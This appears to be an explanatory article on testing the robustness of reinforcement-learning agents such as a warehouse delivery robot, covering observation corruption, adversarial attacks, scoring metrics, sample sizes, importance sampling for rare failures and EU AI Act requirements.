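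As in an SA-MDP, the agent sees a false state $\tilde s_t$ while the true state $s_t$ is unchanged, but here its action can be altered too. Keeping the modules separate lets a tester change only the observations and then add another disruptor to see how the two interact. A disruptor can be random or adversarial and act at fixed intervals or at random times.

The benchmark also separates corruption present in both training and testing from corruption that appears only in testing. The first shows whether an agent can learn to cope with a known problem, and the second shows how it handles an unexpected one. A robustness score is hard to interpret unless the developer discloses which corruptions the agent encountered in training.

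Gu and colleagues tested PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 added to the observed state. Returns fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell further when the agent had trained without noise. The results appear only as curves, so the difference is hard to state precisely.

The same researchers used a language model as an adversary against a PPO agent controlling Ant, a four-legged robot. The language model received the true state and the reward, then wrote a false state for the agent. Its attacks did more damage than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The comparison with noise may be unequal, because the published example code states the limit on the false state only in the language model's instructions and doesn't enforce it. The random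 noise is also unusual in averaging 0.5 rather than zero, so it acts partly like a constant bias. A sound test would clip every attack to the same limit in code.

### Can the corrupted task still be done?

If a corruption makes a task impossible, every agent fails and the test can't distinguish between them. For example, an attacker might swap the labels on two identical-looking sealed boxes. A robot could notice a difference in weight when it lifts them, but if they weigh the same, it has no way to detect the swap.

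*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a formal version of this requirement. An attack ξ is "α-reward-preserving" if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each $Q^*$ is the return of the best policy under one of three conditions: this attack, the worst permitted attack, or no attack. If a delivery robot's best policy succeeds in 98% of deliveries with no attack, and its best policy under the worst permitted attack succeeds in 18%, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave some policy that can succeed in 66%.

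The paper argues that attack strength should depend on the situation. A strong attack near a narrow bridge is useful in training if the agent can learn to take a safer route, but not if it has to cross the bridge.

The method was designed for training. In experiments on HalfCheetah, an agent trained with α = 0.6 did better under attack than agents trained with a fixed or randomly chosen attack size. Testers can use the same definition but usually can't compute it, because nobody knows the best possible policy for a complex task. During training, a slightly older copy of the agent is used in place of that policy. Using such a copy in a test would be circular, because any attack that defeated the agent might then look unfairly strong.

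A more practical check is to show that a person or another policy can do the corrupted task with the same inputs. The company could train a specialist policy on that one corruption, or have a person drive the robot remotely while seeing only the corrupted data. If either succeeds in 80% of deliveries, at least that level is achievable. If both fail, a better policy may still succeed. *AgentPerturb* had a language model judge whether its tasks were solvable, which takes less effort but is weaker evidence than an actual success. A controller that knows the true state can show only that the task is physically possible.

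An evaluation should also check whether a failure was physically avoidable, but the result can depend on when the check starts. One of the search methods used by Warner and colleagues produced nine collisions. In four of them, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, so the researchers classed those as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. But the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, on average. Many collisions that could have been avoided earlier are unavoidable by that point, so a solvability check should start when the corruption starts.

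### When does stopping count as success?

Stopping and calling for help should count as full success when the solvability check finds no safe way to finish the task. When the task can still be done, a safe stop should score lower than a delivery but higher than a collision. Otherwise the robot may learn to keep driving when its sensors fail, as the maze robot with noisy lidar did.

The company might value a delivery at 1, a call for help at 0.6 and a collision at −10. If the robot continues with probability $p$ of delivering safely, and otherwise collides, continuing is better than calling for help when

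$$p - 10(1-p) > 0.6$$

This requires $p$ to be above 96.4%. The company should choose these values before testing, because different costs could change which robot looks best. It should also report how often the robot calls for help on clean deliveries, because a robot that always calls never has an accident but does no work.

### Matched runs and stronger attacks

Each corrupted delivery should have a matching clean run with the same order, shelf, starting position and random seed, as in *LIBERO-MOR*. The corruption needs its own random-number generator. If it shares one with the simulator, adding camera noise could also change when a forklift crosses the aisle.

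Three control runs can catch mistakes in the test:

- Run the corruption software at zero strength. The score should match the clean score.
- Give the robot observations from unrelated deliveries. Its score should fall.
- Run any filter or detector without an attack, since some of the filters in *RoAd-RL* seemed to do more harm than the attacks.

The next step is to add deliberate attacks, starting with those that take little compute. The company might begin with random errors at the full budget, then try many random errors and keep the most damaging, and then train an adversary such as SA-RL. Gradient attacks with several starting points can follow. The strongest tests should target the robot's filters and policy together.

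Every attack needs a stated computing budget, such as 50 hours on one graphics processor and 20,000 practice deliveries. Plotting the lowest score found so far against computing time is also useful. If the curve is still falling when the budget runs out, a longer search would probably find an even lower score. The company should then run the most damaging attack on new deliveries, because the lowest score in a large search is partly due to luck.

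Developers shouldn't see every corruption in advance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in HalfCheetah experiments, an agent trained against one attack size was less robust to much smaller or much larger attacks. A hidden test should therefore include new severities as well as new types of corruption. If developers practise with dirty lenses and five-second freezes, the hidden test could use a cracked lens and a twelve-second freeze. Developers learn something about the hidden test from each score they receive, so the tester has to replace the hidden corruptions from time to time.

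### Turning the results into scores

The robot's success rates under eight corruptions might look like this:

| Corruption | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Camera noise | 94 |
| Dim lighting | 90 |
| Late order message | 88 |
| Dirty lens | 86 |
| Missing lidar returns | 82 |
| Biased wheel sensor | 74 |
| Forged shelf label | 40 |
| Frozen overview camera | 30 |

Let $S_0$ be the clean score, $S_1$ to $S_K$ the scores under $K$ corruptions, and $\bar S$ the average of those $K$ scores. Then

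$$\text{mean drop} = S_0 - \bar S \qquad \text{retention ratio} = \frac{\bar S}{S_0} \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i S_i$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the CVaR for the worst fraction $q$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{qK}\sum_{i=1}^{qK} S_{(i)}$$

For attacks with an adjustable budget, the area under the score-against-ε curve, divided by the largest budget, is

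$$A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} S(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Suppose an attack on the robot's camera can change each pixel by up to 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 brightness levels, and the robot succeeds 95%, 91%, 80%, 45% and 10% of the time, respectively. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area score of 67%.

| Measure | Value for the robot | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
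| Mean drop | 22 points | Two severe failures among mostly mild losses |
| Retention ratio | 77% | The clean score, since a fall from 50% to 38% gives about the same ratio |
| Worst case | 30% | How likely a frozen camera is, and how the robot handles the other faults |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 35% | Which faults are in the worst quarter, and how much they differ |
| Area under the curve | 67% | The budget at which performance collapses |

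The area also depends heavily on the largest budget tested. If that were 4 instead of 8, the same robot would score 89%.

The worst case tends to look worse than it is when each condition has few episodes. If the true success rate were 80% under all eight corruptions, and the company ran 50 deliveries under each, the lowest result would average about 72%. Measuring the success rate on new deliveries under the apparent worst corruption removes this bias.

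CVaR can also be an average over the worst episodes instead of the worst conditions, but that version is not very informative when results are pass-or-fail. If the robot fails 6% of deliveries, the worst 5% are all failures and the CVaR is zero, the same as if it failed half the time. A graded outcome, such as the cost of the damage, makes the measure more useful.

### How many episodes are enough?

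If the robot succeeds in 190 of 200 independent deliveries, its success rate is 95% with a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} = 0.030$$

or three percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0% and 100%, runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. A robot that scored 93% on the same number of deliveries might be just as good.

Matching episodes makes a comparison somewhat more precise. For example, dirt on the lens might lower the number of successful deliveries from 190 to 170, with 24 deliveries succeeding only when the lens is clean and four only when it is dirty. The drop is ten points, with a margin of error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.8 if the company ignored the pairing. Pairing helps more when the same deliveries tend to succeed or fail in both runs.

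These calculations assume independent deliveries. If the 200 consist of 40 different orders with five seeds each, some orders may be hard every time. With $m$ seeds per order and a correlation $r$ between their outcomes, $n$ episodes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r$ = 0.5, the 200 deliveries are worth only 67, and the margin grows from 3.0 points to 5.2. This correction applies if the 40 orders stand in for all the orders the warehouse will receive. In the extreme case, a deterministic robot in a deterministic simulator does exactly the same thing every time, so repeating an episode adds no information.

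A test without any failures can also mislead. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent deliveries is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in $n$ independent episodes gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Showing that the robot has fewer than one accident in 10,000 deliveries would take about 30,000 deliveries without an accident.

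### Finding rare failures without losing count

Adversarial search can find rare failures with far fewer episodes, but the share of failures in such a search isn't the failure rate in normal use. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how to use a search and still estimate the real rate. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing. Their adversary chose difficult starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture, rather than falsifying observations.

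The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to learn directly which postures were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how likely a fall was from each starting posture, using records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The adversary drew many postures at random and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. It needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find failures for the car, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

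To estimate the real failure rate, they used *importance sampling*, which oversamples risky conditions and then gives each result less weight to compensate. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For the warehouse robot, suppose that glare from a loading door affects 1% of deliveries. The company runs 1,000 test deliveries, half of them with glare. Each failure with glare has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure without it has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 deliveries fail with glare and none fail without it, the estimated failure rate is

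$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

A random sample of 1,000 deliveries would include about ten with glare and perhaps one failure. However, the estimate can be fragile. One failure without glare would add 1.98/1,000, nearly tripling the estimate to 0.3%. If the test had left out all deliveries without glare, the estimate would have missed any failures among them.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. Random testing needed 11,000 episodes for the car and 510,000 for the humanoid, while importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent they compared in another test, 36 never failed during random testing. Random testing couldn't rank those 36, but the adversarial method identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing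 would be expected to pick.

The method works only if the weaker agents fail in ways similar to the final agent. If the search misses a type of failure that still happens in normal use, the estimate will usually be too low, but it will occasionally be far too high when a heavily weighted failure turns up. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare failures of language models, warns of the same problem.

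Later work extends the approach to disturbances that continue throughout an episode. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) sampled disturbances based on the system's current state. On four test systems, their estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance-sampling methods.

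In their truck study, Warner and colleagues saw no collisions in 2,000 episodes with random position errors. They then tried two search methods, training each for about 1,000 episodes and testing it on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to cause collisions using errors that are as likely as possible, and it produced collisions in 94.6% of its test episodes. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it produced collisions in 3.1% of its test episodes.

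Those percentages measure how often the searches succeeded, not how often the truck would crash. The random test suggests that collisions occur in fewer than about 0.15% of episodes under the assumed noise. The search that found fewer collisions was arguably more informative, since its errors were more likely and more varied, while adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same collision.

### Objections to testing this way

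The time and money needed for testing are a serious objection. Eight corruptions at three severities, with 200 deliveries for each combination and another 200 clean ones, come to 5,000 deliveries. At five minutes each, these would take 417 hours, not counting any attacks. However, simulated deliveries can run in parallel, and searching for failures can be cheap. Warner and colleagues paid about 2 cents in computing for each collision found by adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for each found by the other method, excluding engineers' time.

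Physical tests have to be smaller than simulated ones. With 20 deliveries per condition, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test can detect a collapse but not a modest decline. The company could test the worst simulated corruptions on the real robot, along with a few mild ones to check that the simulator isn't missing something.

Any average over corruptions also depends on arbitrary weights. If robot A succeeds 90% of the time with a dirty lens and 30% with a frozen camera, while robot B manages 80% and 60%, A has the higher average only if dirty lenses make up more than three-quarters of the faults. Maintenance records might establish that share for one warehouse, but not for every buyer. Testers can publish the score for each condition so that buyers can apply their own weights, and can report whether the ranking stays the same under all reasonable weights.

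Developers who know which corruptions a test uses may train for them. This training can be useful, because a robot trained to handle dirty lenses does handle them better, but people may mistake its result for general robustness. Keeping some corruptions hidden from developers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the hidden set is also just a sample of what could go wrong.

Some worst cases will never happen, such as an attack that changes every camera pixel by a carefully calculated amount when nobody on the warehouse floor could carry it out. The robot's score under such an attack still helps engineers find weaknesses, but it is a poor reason to reject the robot. Searches that favour likely errors make the results more relevant for natural faults, but past frequency is weaker evidence of how likely a deliberate attack is. An attack that nobody has tried may become common once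 someone finds that it works.

### What does EU law require in 2026?

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in general terms but doesn't prescribe a noise test or an attack test. The main provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article also requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Developers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to publish scores under corruption. The article calls on the Commission only to encourage benchmark development.

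In 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards had appeared, and it covers quality management. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements.

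Companies may still choose to run these tests as evidence of compliance. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The checklist is an interpretation of the law, and it leaves the choice of conditions to the company. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects.

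The warehouse robot would probably come under separate rules, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan's *Technical perspective*. As summarised by the European Parliament, it requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The Commission also has to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which should apply by 2 August 2028.
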